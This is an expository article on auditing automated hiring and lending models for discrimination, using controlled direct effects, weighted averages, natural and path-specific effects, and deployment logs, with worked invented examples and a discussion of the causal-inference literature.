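# Auditing a deployed model for direct and mediated dependence on a protected attribute, using controlled direct effects and decision logs

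## What the audit asks and the causal terms it uses

Auditors of automated decision systems check, among other things, whether a system treats people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Lenders, employers and courts use statistical models to score or sort people, and many of these systems record each case. An auditor with these records can try to separate two ways the attribute may affect decisions. It may have a direct effect, meaning that changing it would change the decision even with certain other variables held fixed, or a mediated effect through variables that the model uses and that differ between groups, such as income or a test score. The tools come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The central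 measure here is the controlled direct effect, the average change in the decision when the attribute changes and the intermediate variable is held at the same value for everyone.

An employer who finds direct dependence on the protected attribute can change the model, but one who finds that a certificate requirement accounts for the whole gap has to ask whether the job needs the certificate. The law also often treats the two cases differently.

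### The hiring example

Suppose an employer uses a model to decide which applicants advance to an interview. The model advances 46% of applicants in group 1 and 62% in group 0, a gap of 16 percentage points. Some applicants hold a professional certificate, which helps them advance. Group affects who holds a certificate, as does region, because courses are easier to find in some places. Group and region may also affect the decision directly. Throughout, A denotes group, M the certificate (1 if the applicant holds it), C region, and Y the decision (1 if the applicant advances).

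Some audits stop at the gap. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, describe New York City's Local Law 144, under which automated hiring tools need a yearly bias audit that reports selection rates and impact ratios, normally from historical data. The impact ratio here is 46/62, or 0.74, which falls short of the 0.8 in the American four-fifths rule. An employer who fails such an audit still does not know which factors produced the disparity, as Barach (2026) complains in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. Three invented models, with region left out for simplicity, show how little the gap settles:

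| Invented model | Hold certificate (group 0 / group 1) | Holders who advance (0 / 1) | Non-holders who advance (0 / 1) | All who advance (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores group | 80% / 40% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% | 62% / 46% |
| Penalises group 1 | 50% / 50% | 82% / 66% | 42% / 26% | 62% / 46% |
| Favours group 1 | 64% / 20% | 80% / 86% | 30% / 36% | 62% / 46% |

The model that ignores group produces the full 16 points through the certificate alone. The one that penalises group 1 takes off 16 points whether or not the applicant is certified. The last is the awkward case: it gives group 1 a six-point advantage over group 0 applicants with the same certificate status, and group 1 still ends up 16 points behind. So the raw gap does not fix even the sign of the direct effect. (The running example has its own direct-effect figures, which come later, with the case where the effect varies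 from cell to cell.)

### Reading the diagram

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first affects the second. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) adds two conditions: the diagram includes every common cause of any pair of its variables, and no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In the hiring example, the arrows are A → M, C → M and M → Y, and possibly A → Y and C → Y. Missing arrows are claims too. The lack of an arrow between A and C means that neither affects the other and that they share no cause. If the two groups tend to live in different regions, that claim is false and the diagram needs another arrow.

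The certificate is a mediator, because group affects it and it in turn affects the decision. If the model uses region, then region is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the certificate and the decision. Certificate holders then advance more often partly because many of them come from a region that makes the model more likely to advance them. An auditor who attributes the whole difference to the certificate overstates its effect.

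The certificate is also a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet, here from A and C. This means that the natural next step, comparing the two groups among certificate holders only, can mislead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each group splits evenly between north and south. In group 0, 90% of northerners and 70% of southerners hold the certificate; in group 1, 60% and 20% do. Among certificate holders, 56% of group 0 come from the north, against 75% of group 1. Group and region are unrelated in the full pool but associated among certificate holders, because a group 1 applicant who got the certificate probably had the advantage of coming from the north.

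If the model now adds 20 points for the north and takes 4 points off group 1, certificate holders in the two groups advance at rates only a quarter of a point apart, which almost completely hides the penalty. Comparing certificate holders within each region reveals the 4-point penalty, but the auditor cannot make that comparison if nobody logged region.

### Setting a variable and observing it

Statisticians use potential outcomes to define an effect without reference to any particular dataset. Y(a,m) is the decision an applicant would receive if group took the value a and the certificate took the value m. Each applicant has four potential outcomes: Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1). The log shows only one of them, such as Y(1,0) for an uncertified applicant from group 1, and the other three remain unknown.

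Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with eight imaginary students and a college preparation programme. Their table lists each student's readiness score on a ten-point scale both with and without the programme, and the average difference is 1.625 points. A researcher would see only one score per student, and so could only compare the four who took part, who average 7.75, with the four who did not, who average 5.5. That difference is 2.25 points, which is larger than the programme's average effect because the two groups differed to begin with.

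The do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, expresses the same distinction in probability notation. P(Y=1 | M=1) is the share of certificate holders who advance. P(Y=1 | do(M=1)) is the share of all applicants who would advance if everyone received the certificate. In the diagram, do(M=1) removes the arrows into M, because group and region no longer determine who has a certificate. The two quantities differ in the example whenever region affects the decision, because certificate holders come disproportionately from the north.

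The total effect of group on the decision is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the average over applicants and Y(a) is the decision when group is set to a and the certificate takes whatever value it would then have. In the example no arrow points into A, so the total effect equals the raw gap of 46 − 62 = −16 points. With real attributes, the raw gap does not always equal the total effect. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) distinguishes biological sex, which is roughly random at birth, from race, which depends on ancestry and everything that comes with it. A raw difference between men and women can therefore come close to a total effect, but treating a raw difference between racial groups as a total effect requires further assumptions about what else differs between them.

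An effect is identified when the distribution of the logged data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes its value. Estimation comes afterwards and concerns how accurately that value can be calculated from a finite log. The table of invented models shows the difference. If the log holds only A and Y, all three models produce the same data, so the direct effect is not identified, however many rows are added. If the log also holds the certificate column, and we keep the assumption that region plays no part, the three models produce different data and the direct effect is identified. How many applicants fall in each cell, and which regression to fit if there are too few, are questions of estimation.

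Older mediation analysis did not separate these steps. It defined the direct effect as the coefficient on A in a regression that also contained M, so the effect had no meaning apart from the regression. This practice persists. Nguyen and colleagues looked at articles with a mediation analysis in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 and found that under 4% took the causal approach. An auditor who reads that a model has "a direct effect of group" should check whether the phrase refers to a causal effect or only to a regression coefficient.

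### What the auditor holds

A deployment log is a stored record of a system's inputs and decisions during use, collected without any experiment. For a hiring model, it would typically contain the applicant's input fields, the score, the decision, the time and the model version. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* lists similar contents for current logs (inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions, errors) and argues that they leave out human involvement, including who owned the final decision.

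That omission matters in recruitment. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which software parses the résumé, turns it into numbers, scores it and draws up a shortlist, after which a recruiter decides. The audit has to define Y as the outcome of one of these steps. In the hiring example, Y is the model's choice whether to advance an applicant and excludes the recruiter's later preference. Records of the steps may also be stored in different places. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveyed more than 25 logging formats and found none that captured the whole path to a decision.

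*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, to build in automatic event logging. It applies to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. The article lists minimum fields only for biometric identification, so a recruitment log could comply without recording region or group. Solozobov notes that the Act's minimum retention period is six months, so an auditor who arrives a year after a complaint may find that the relevant records have been deleted.

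Beyond the log, the auditor's position depends on access to the model, and three levels matter for what follows:

- **Logs only.** The auditor compares past cases, and any causal claim rests on assumptions about why those cases differ.
- **Logs plus the right to query the model.** The auditor can also submit files of their own design, such as a logged application with one field changed, and see what comes back.
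- **Full internals.** The auditor can also inspect the model's parameters, code and training data.

These correspond closely to the observational studies, experiments and direct inspections that Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) distinguish in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*. The usual colour terms are less reliable. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "grey-box" for access to deployment logs without model internals, whereas *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it for a partial view of the internals.

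Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should have at least query access, since it yields evidence about the specific model in use. This access helps with only part of the diagram, because queries can show how the model responds to group, certificate and region, but not how group came to affect who holds a certificate. That effect arose outside the model, before anyone applied. Providers also sometimes update models silently, which, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, breaks reproducibility. Without the version field, the auditor may be querying a different model from the one that made the logged decisions.

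### "Direct" depends on the list of mediators

"Direct" means only that an effect does not pass through the mediators held fixed, so the size of a direct effect depends on which mediators the auditor lists.

Suppose the hiring model uses only the certificate and whether a current employee referred the applicant, and that group affects both. If the certificate is the only listed mediator, group has a direct effect on the decision, carried entirely by referrals. If referrals are also listed, the direct effect is zero. Both calculations are correct. For any model that does not take group as an input, the direct effect is zero by construction once every input that group affects is listed. An auditor who fixes forty inputs and reports "no direct effect" has learned about the model's use of the group field, but not whether the forty inputs are acceptable.

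People disagree about which traits are part of race, and so should vary in a test, and which are merely connected to it and should stay fixed. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises the worry that no firm boundary separates the two. The choice can change a finding. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, reanalysed the votes from an experiment on how Hispanic voters judge candidates in a Spanish-language campaign. The same votes showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when the candidates' other traits were equal across ethnic groups, but showed a preference when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

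### Whether race can be a cause at all

All these definitions involve changing A, but a long-standing objection is that nobody can change a person's race. The statistician Paul Holland summarized this objection in 1986 with the slogan "no causation without manipulation." On this view, a claim about an attribute's effect has no clear meaning if no conceivable experiment could assign that attribute.

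The usual reply is to study the effect of the attribute as the decision-maker perceives it. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2022) considers prosecutors who decide on charges after reading a police report. A researcher cannot change the suspect's race but can change the word in the report, and the effect is the resulting difference in charging rates. Résumé studies use the same logic. In the best-known one, recounted by Vecchione and colleagues, researchers answered over 1,300 job advertisements with fictitious résumés that varied signals of race. The reply is strongest for a deployed model, because the model receives only a file about the applicant, and an auditor can edit that file. If the file has no group field, the auditor has to edit a signal such as the name, which may also convey other information.

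Critics reply that perceived race is a poor substitute for race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) reports this criticism and Pearl's alternative, which does not require a feasible experiment. The moon's gravity causes the tides even though nobody can switch it off, and a causal model can define what switching it off would mean. Leavitt defends potential outcomes against the related objection that an effect of race must hold all else equal and therefore leaves out what race is. Leavitt responds that all else need not be held equal, and that a comparison in which the associated traits also vary is still a well-defined effect.

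The reply that appeals to recorded race creates a timing problem for mediation analysis. Gaebler and colleagues observe that the contents of a police report come after the officer's perception of the suspect's race but before the prosecutor's. Likewise, if A means the group field at the moment the model reads it, the applicant earned the certificate earlier, so A cannot have affected it. This removes the arrow A → M and any mediated effect. To keep the arrow, the auditor must define A as lifetime group membership and rely on the kind of hypothetical changes Pearl uses.

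The direct effect is less sensitive to this choice. If the model's only inputs are group, certificate and region, then changing A for applicants with the same certificate status in the same region gives the same difference under either meaning. The two meanings give different direct effects when group also affects an input the auditor has not listed, such as the wording of the résumé. The direct effect of lifelong group membership then includes its effect through that wording, whereas editing the group field leaves the wording unchanged.

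## The controlled direct effect and its weighted versions

With the certificate as the only listed mediator, the controlled direct effect is

CDE(m) = E[Y(1,m)] − E[Y(0,m)]

The first term is the share of all applicants who would advance if everyone belonged to group 1 and had certificate status m. The second is the same share with everyone in group 0. Both terms cover all applicants, so they have the same mix of regions. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the four combinations of exposure and mediator (here, group and certificate) as four levels of a single treatment, and each CDE(m) compares two of them.

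There is one effect for each value of m, and the values need not agree. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring model penalises group 1 only when the certificate is missing:

| Certificate status set for everyone | Would advance, all in group 0 | Would advance, all in group 1 | CDE(m), in points | Applicants who have this status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0) | 40% | 30% | −10 | 30% |
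| Certificate (m = 1) | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |

An auditor can combine these effects into one number, called a weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE). Weighting each effect by how common its certificate status is gives 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 0 = −3 points.

The idea comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that randomising an exposure alone cannot separate its direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. If the exposure and intermediate interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other, even randomising both cannot separate the two effects. A trial that randomises both can still estimate how much of the disease due to the exposure would disappear if doctors controlled the intermediate.

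In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) formally defined the controlled direct effect, first for one person and then on average, and called it prescriptive because the analyst prescribes the mediator's value. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. Anyone deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs to know the drug's effect both with and without aspirin. Similarly, an employer who plans to pay for every applicant's certificate would look at CDE(1), which is zero in the table, so the employer could expect the penalty to disappear. Nguyen and colleagues therefore group controlled direct effects with the effects of hypothetical interventions, separately from effects that aim to explain a total effect.

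In a linear model without interaction, CDE(m) is the same for every m and equals the coefficient on A, so older mediation analysis could use a single regression coefficient. Automated decisions seldom fit such a model. Even when the score is linear, a cut-off usually turns it into a yes or no. Taking two points off the score then changes many decisions among applicants near the cut-off and few among the rest. If certificate holders mostly score well above the cut-off, the effect on decisions will be smaller for them, even though the effect on scores is the same for everyone.

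### Why subtraction does not give an indirect effect

Subtracting CDE(m) from the total effect does not, in general, give the effect through the certificate. The figures in the table show why. If we leave region out for now and assume that group has no influence on who holds a certificate, so that 70% of each group holds one, then group 0 advances at a rate of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 70 = 61%, and group 1 at 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 58%. The total effect is −3 points, none of which passes through the certificate.

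Subtracting CDE(0) from the total effect leaves +7 points, and subtracting CDE(1) leaves −3. An auditor who used the first difference would report that the certificate helps group 1, and one who used the second would report that it hurts group 1, although no effect passes through the certificate. The differences arise because the total effect reflects the actual mix of holders and non-holders, while each CDE(m) assigns everyone the same certificate status.

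In *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012) note that the controlled effect can depend in this way on the value of a variable that is not a mediator, and conclude that defining an indirect effect by subtraction from the total effect makes little sense. Pearl gives a more basic reason why the controlled effect has no indirect counterpart. Holding the certificate fixed blocks the path through it, but holding a variable fixed cannot block the direct path while leaving the indirect one open.

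*Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) notes that subtraction does work when group and certificate do not interact. The review *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds the condition that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome. When group and certificate do interact, the standard way to get a matching indirect effect is to use the natural direct effect, which leaves each person's mediator at the value it would have under one fixed value of A.

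### Two averages with the same name

The weighted average also avoids this problem. In the example it equals −3, and subtracting it from the total effect of −3 leaves zero, as it should. Hoshino (2020), in *Identification of causal direct-indirect effects without untestable assumptions*, defined the WCDE with this property in mind. Each applicant has a direct effect at the certificate status they actually hold, and the WCDE is the average of those effects over the pool. Hoshino calls the total effect minus the WCDE the implied indirect effect, and proves that it is zero whenever A changes nobody's mediator. This holds because an applicant whose certificate status would be the same in either group also has that status in the data, so their total effect equals the direct effect included in the WCDE.

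A second theorem gives conditions under which data reveal this average. Roughly, among applicants from the same region, neither group nor certificate status may be related to how those applicants would fare, on average, under each combination of the two. Write d(m,c) for the cell effect, the direct effect of group among people with certificate status m in region c. Hoshino's WCDE is then

Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m given c) d(m,c)

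where Σ_c and Σ_m mean a sum over all regions and all certificate values. The weights P(m given c) are conditional: northern applicants are weighted by how common the certificate is in the north, and southern applicants by how common it is in the south.

Two later works on fairness use the same name for a different average. Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, and Lin, Guo and Gan (2025), in *Optimal Adjustment Sets for Nonparametric Estimation of Weighted Controlled Direct Effect*, weight by P(m), the share of the whole pool with each mediator value:

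Σ_m P(m) CDE(m) = Σ_m P(m) Σ_c P(c) d(m,c)

They include only mediators that are direct causes of the decision. Suppose group affects who attends a preparation course, attendance affects who gets the certificate, and the model uses only the certificate. Fixing the certificate then blocks the whole path, so the average doesn't include attendance.

Maasch and colleagues chose the controlled direct effect for audits because it needs fewer untestable assumptions and less knowledge of the causal diagram than the alternatives. They average it to report a single value without assuming no interaction. Lin and colleagues give similar reasons and add that controlled effects often differ between subpopulations, which makes any single CDE(m) hard to generalise.

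Both averages are special cases of what Didelez and colleagues call the standardized direct effect. The analyst draws the mediator from a chosen distribution, which may depend on confounders but not on A, and then compares the outcome under the two values of A. They liken this to comparing death rates in two towns after giving both the same age distribution, so that the towns' different ages cannot produce a difference in the adjusted rates. For the same reason, a difference between the groups' certificate rates cannot by itself produce a non-zero WCDE.

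Lin and colleagues trace their version to the first edition of Pearl's book *Causality* (2000), as do Maasch and colleagues. The "average direct effect" in that book fixes every direct cause of the outcome other than A and weights each combination of those causes by how often it occurs. Pearl's later work made clear that only the mediators need fixing, so Lin and colleagues replace the full list of causes with the mediators. This substitution can change the result. If certificate and region are both direct causes of the decision, Pearl's original weights are P(m,c), which is P(c) times P(m given c). Pearl's 2000 formula therefore agrees with Hoshino's average, but the marginal version can differ from it.

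### The argument for marginal weights and its cost

Lin and colleagues defend weighting by P(m). They argue that CDE(m) already averages over the confounders C, so weights that depend on C would account for the confounders twice. Such weights would treat the mediator as another confounder and produce a separate effect for each region, when the auditor wanted one figure for the population. Lin and colleagues also object to using P(m) times P(c given m) as the weights, arguing that this averages the effect at each m over the wrong mix of confounders.

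Hoshino's formula weights the cell effects before averaging over regions, so it gives a single figure. The complaint about separate regional effects would hold if someone multiplied CDE(m) by P(m given c) and stopped there. Lin and colleagues' other objection is stronger. In their rewriting, the conditional version averages the effect at m = 0 over the regions where uncertified applicants live. That inner average is not CDE(0), which uses the regional mix of the whole pool. Only the marginal version is always an average of the CDE(m) values.

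The marginally weighted version ignores the link between the mediator and the confounders. Suppose CDE(0) is still −10 and CDE(1) is still 0, but applicants again differ by region. Half come from the north, where 90% hold a certificate, and half from the south, where 50% do, so 70% hold one overall. Membership of group 1 directly lowers the outcome by 20 points for uncertified southerners and has no direct effect on anyone else. Marginal weights again give −3. But uncertified southerners make up a quarter of the pool, so the average direct effect over the actual applicants is a quarter of −20, or −5, which is what conditional weights give. The marginal version understates the harm because it applies the overall certification rate of 70% to the south, where the rate is 50%.

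The repair that motivated Hoshino fails here too. If group has no influence on certificates, the total effect is also −5, and subtracting the marginal WCDE leaves −2 points even though certificates mediate none of the effect. Lin and colleagues describe their average as the direct effect under natural variation in the mediator, but the variation is natural only when the mediator is considered separately from region. The two averages differ only when the direct effect depends on certificate and region jointly, and an auditor who suspects that it does should say which weights produced the reported number. The conditional weights seem better for measuring how much the model disadvantaged the people who applied.

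### Hoshino's simulation

Hoshino also used a simulation to compare the WCDE with the usual estimator of the natural direct effect. The simulated treatment, which plays the part of A, raises the share of cases with the mediator from about 19% to about 81%. Its controlled effect on a continuous outcome averages 0.6 without the mediator and 0.8 with it. Hoshino generated 10,000 datasets of 4,000 cases for each setting, varying the treated share (1%, 10%, 30% and 50%) and the covariance between potential mediator values and potential outcomes (from −0.15 to +0.15). Nonzero covariance violates an assumption of the usual estimator.

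With no covariance, both estimators were close to correct. The true natural direct effect was 0.70, and at the extreme covariances the usual estimator was off by about −0.19 and +0.19. The WCDE estimator's average error never exceeded about 0.001. At a covariance of −0.15, the true natural indirect effect is almost zero, but the usual method attributes roughly 0.19 to the mediator.

Hoshino judged each estimator against its own target, the WCDE for one and the natural direct effect for the other. When half the cases are treated, both targets are 0.70, so the difference in targets matters less than the source of the data. Hoshino evaluated the WCDE estimator for a design in which the experimenter randomises the treatment in one part of the sample and both treatment and mediator in the other. Employers don't assign professional certificates at random, so an auditor using a deployment log has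 to compare groups among people who obtained their certificates in the ordinary way. An unlogged cause of both certificate and decision can bias that comparison for either target. With equal groups and no confounders, the log formula for the WCDE is identical to the usual formula for the natural direct effect averaged over the two groups. Hoshino accepts that without a randomised mediator the required assumption is untestable, though still weaker than the one natural effects need. The near-zero bias is therefore good evidence for the experimental design but weak evidence of how the WCDE would perform on logs.

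The WCDE also depends on who is in the data. In the simulation, it rose from 0.64 when 1% of cases were treated to 0.65 at 10%, 0.675 at 30% and 0.70 at 50%. The controlled effects stayed the same, but a larger treated group meant that more cases had the mediator, which put more weight on the larger of the two effects. Two employers who use the same hiring model could therefore get different WCDEs if group 1 makes up a different share of their applicants, whether the weights are marginal or conditional. Hoshino's remedy is to reweight the two groups to a chosen share. An auditor who compares one year's log with the next would need a similar adjustment to avoid mistaking a change in the applicant pool for a change in the model.

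### What a non-zero value shows, and what a zero does not

If the causal diagram is right, a true WCDE other than zero means that group membership changes some decisions while the listed mediators stay fixed. Lin and colleagues do not assume that the data contain every mediator, so the effect is direct only relative to the observed ones. It may still run through something unlogged, such as a referral from a current employee. Maasch and colleagues use the WCDE only as a qualitative indicator of direct discrimination, which is sensible because its size depends on the weights and the applicant pool.

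A WCDE of zero is much weaker evidence that there is no direct effect than a nonzero value is that there is one. Suppose the model takes 7 points off group 1 applicants without a certificate and adds 3 points for those with one. If 30% of applicants lack a certificate and 70% have one, the WCDE is 0.3 × (−7) + 0.7 × 3 = 0, even though group affects how the model scores every applicant. Maasch and colleagues warn about this kind of cancellation and urge caution about zeros.

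They also state that the controlled direct effect is non-zero if and only if a direct path exists. A non-zero CDE(m) does require a direct path, but a direct path can exist when CDE(m) is zero. In the table at the start of this section, CDE(1) is zero even though uncertified applicants in group 1 lose 10 points. Pearl's definition for individuals is weaker. A has a controlled direct effect on a person's outcome if changing A would change that outcome for at least one setting of the other variables.

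Reporting each CDE(m) beside the average would reveal the model that takes off 7 points and adds 3, but not one that takes 10 points off group 1 in the north and adds 10 in the south. If half the applicants live in each region, every CDE(m) is zero, like the average. Splitting the comparison by region reveals both effects. But if the model instead favoured group 1 applicants with long résumés and penalised those with short ones, and nobody logged résumé length, the two effects could cancel within every cell the auditor can form.

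## Natural and path-specific effects, and which paths count as discrimination

Most causal fairness audits use natural effects, because a natural direct effect comes with a matching indirect effect and a controlled one does not. In the hiring example, let M(0) be the certificate status an applicant would have as a member of group 0, and M(1) the status they would have in group 1. The natural direct effect (NDE) changes the group and leaves every applicant with M(0):

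NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect (NIE) keeps the group fixed in the decision itself and changes the certificate from M(0) to M(1):

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug. The drug helps this patient only in combination with aspirin. Without treatment the patient would take no aspirin, so the drug has no natural direct effect on them. It does have a controlled direct effect if we fix the aspirin at a non-zero dose.

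The two natural effects add up to the total effect in three steps:

1. The total effect is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].
2. Leaving the certificate alone is the same as setting it to the value it would take anyway, so the total effect is also E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))].
3. Subtracting and adding E[Y(1, M(0))] gives {E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]} + {E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]}, which is NIE + NDE.

Take the invented model that advances 40% of uncertified applicants in group 0, 30% of those in group 1, and 70% of certificate holders in either. Suppose now that 80% of applicants would hold the certificate as members of group 0 and 40% as members of group 1, and leave region out. The shares who advance are:

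| Group used in the decision | Certificates as in group 0 | Certificates as in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 64% | 52% |
| Group 1 | 62% | 46% |

The total effect is 46 − 64 = −18 points. Changing the group first gives an NDE of −2, and changing the certificates afterwards gives an NIE of −16. The auditor could also change the certificates first, which gives an indirect effect of −12, and then the group, which gives a direct effect of −6. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) derives both versions. The direct effect is larger when the certificates change first because more applicants then lack a certificate, and the penalty applies only to them.

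When the versions are mixed, a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of −12 leave 4 points of the −18 total unexplained, because group and certificate interact. Pearl defines the indirect effect with the group held at 0, which gives −12 here. In his theorem, the total effect therefore equals the NDE minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0. That reverse effect is +16, and −2 − 16 = −18. Adding Pearl's two effects gives the total effect in linear models without interaction. According to *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018), Robins and Greenland called the pair that sums to the total effect even with interaction the "pure direct effect" and the "total indirect effect".

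If the employer treated everyone as a member of group 0, the gap would shrink from 18 points to 12. If instead group 1 held certificates at group 0's rate and the model stayed the same, the gap would shrink to 2.

### The cross-world assumption

The 62% in the table is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70. This calculation assumes that the 20% of applicants who would lack a certificate in group 0 would do as well as anyone else if they were uncertified members of group 1. In symbols, Y(1,m) must be independent of M(0) among people with the same confounders C. This assumption is called "cross-world" because Y(1,m) describes a world in which the applicant belongs to group 1, and M(0) describes one in which the same applicant belongs to group 0.

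No experiment that assigns people to groups and certificates can guarantee this. Experimenters who could assign both at random would learn the four advancement rates above. Suppose the penalty never helps anyone and never affects certificate holders. Then 10% of all applicants would, if uncertified, advance in group 0 but not in group 1, but the experimenters could not tell which 10%. If all of them would hold a certificate as members of group 0, the NDE is zero, because they keep that certificate in the comparison. If as many of them as possible would lack one, the NDE is −8 points, the worst possible value, because applicants who would be uncertified in group 0 and still advance make up only 8% of the pool. The calculated −2 is right only if the 10% are equally common among people who would and would not hold a certificate in group 0.

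Every experiment that assigns group, certificate or both could give the same results in all these cases. The controlled direct effects are also the same in every case, −10 without the certificate and 0 with it. Estimating them doesn't require the assumption because they compare E[Y(1,m)] with E[Y(0,m)], and an experimenter could in principle observe each average by assigning everyone in one trial arm the same group and certificate status.

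Pearl traces the difficulty to the need to test the same person twice, once in each group, which is rarely feasible. Software partly escapes this, because an auditor can submit one applicant's file twice with a different group field. With logs alone the auditor has to rely on the diagram. The cross-world condition follows if the logged confounders cover every common cause of certificate and decision, group affects none of them, and the remaining influences on each variable are independent of one another. The NDE is then

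NDE = Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m given A = 0, c) d(m,c)

where d(m,c) is the cell effect. Hoshino's weighted controlled direct effect uses the same cell effects with weights P(m given c), which pool the two groups. In the example, group 0's certificates give −2, group 1's give −6, and a pool with equal numbers of each gives −4. If the cell effects hardly vary, this choice hardly matters.

### Following the effect along chosen paths

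An auditor may object to some mediated effects but accept others. A path-specific effect is the part of the effect of A on the decision that travels along chosen arrows. Pearl defined it by letting variables respond to the change from group 0 to group 1 along the chosen arrows, and respond as if the group were still 0 along all others. The NDE is the special case in which the only chosen arrow is A → Y.

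Suppose group affects who attends a selective college. Attendance helps applicants get the certificate, and the model also rewards attendance directly. The employer considers the certificate relevant to the job but does not want the model to reward attendance itself.

```
                      certificate
                     ↗           ↘
group  →  college  ─────────────→  decision
```

The path through the certificate is permitted, and the direct path from college to the decision is forbidden. To isolate the permitted path, the certificate must depend on the college status the applicant would have in group 1, while the decision must depend directly on the college status the same applicant would have in group 0. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in the position of college status a recanting witness, after a witness who changes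 their story.

They proved that such a variable makes the path-specific effect impossible to compute, even from every experiment that one could run on the variables in the diagram. The proof builds two models that agree on all those experiments and disagree on the effect. In hiring terms, imagine two pools, each with three equally common types of applicant:

| Type | Pool 1: attends college in group 0 / group 1 | Pool 2: attends college in group 0 / group 1 |
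|---|---|---|
| a | No / Yes | Yes / Yes |
| b | Yes / No | Yes / No |
| c | Yes / No | No / No |

In both pools, two thirds attend as members of group 0 and one third as members of group 1, so no experiment on attendance can distinguish the pools. Suppose every attendee and nobody else earns the certificate, and the model advances anyone with either credential plus a random half of the rest. If everything is as in group 0, five sixths of each pool advance. If only the permitted path is switched to group 1, everyone in pool 1 advances, because type a applicants gain a certificate and the others keep the credit for college. In pool 2 the share stays at five sixths. The effect along the permitted path is therefore about +17 percentage points in pool 1 and zero in pool 2.

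Avin and colleagues also proved the converse: in diagrams without unlogged common causes, experiments determine the effect if there is no recanting witness. Every computable effect is equivalent to one in which the analyst switches off only arrows that leave A. An auditor can therefore ask whether group's influence on college should count. But except in special cases such as linear models, the auditor can't count that influence where college affects the certificate and ignore it where college directly affects the decision.

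The auditor can often still get a coarser answer. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) treats a diagram in which, translated to this example, group also affects the certificate and the decision directly, making four paths in total. The auditor can determine from the logs the separate effects of the direct path and the path through the certificate alone, but only the combined effect of the two paths through college. Unlogged confounders make these effects harder to determine. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four ways to compute the effect of the path through the certificate alone, using proxy variables in place of the unlogged confounders. These methods require assumptions about how the proxies relate to the missing measurements.

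### How fairness audits use these effects

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, start from a loan model in which race may affect the loan directly, through postcode, or through income. They treat the direct path as direct discrimination. They count paths through postcode as indirect discrimination because lenders have used neighbourhoods to exclude racial groups (redlining). They accept the path through income as explainable.

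Their algorithm computes the effect along the direct path and the effect along all paths that contain a redlining attribute, and reports discrimination when either exceeds a threshold τ. It checks for discrimination against either group. The two effects do not necessarily add up to the combined effect of both sets of paths, so an auditor should not present them as shares of a total.

The threshold τ = 0.05, or five percentage points, is a convention that the auditor has to defend. Zhang and colleagues give it as an example and attribute it to Britain's 1975 sex discrimination legislation. The test in the Sex Discrimination Act 1975 was whether a "considerably smaller" proportion of one sex could comply with a requirement, and the Act did not specify a percentage. The Equality Act 2010 has since replaced it.

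In their example, the redlining effect can't be identified from the data if income affects where people can afford to live. Income is then a recanting witness, because it lies on both a redlining path (race → income → postcode → loan) and an explainable one (race → income → loan).

Zhang and colleagues assume that nothing in the diagram causes the protected attribute, which makes the raw gap equal to the total effect. Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim dropped that assumption in *Fairness in Decision-Making* (2018) and split the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The spurious part arises because the groups differ in their confounders for reasons other than an effect of A. Plečko and Bareinboim extended this approach in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2024). Their "standard fairness model" sorts all variables into four blocks, A, C, M and Y, and allows A and C to share unlogged causes.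 The analyst doesn't need to know the arrows inside each block but must assume that no other hidden common causes connect the blocks.

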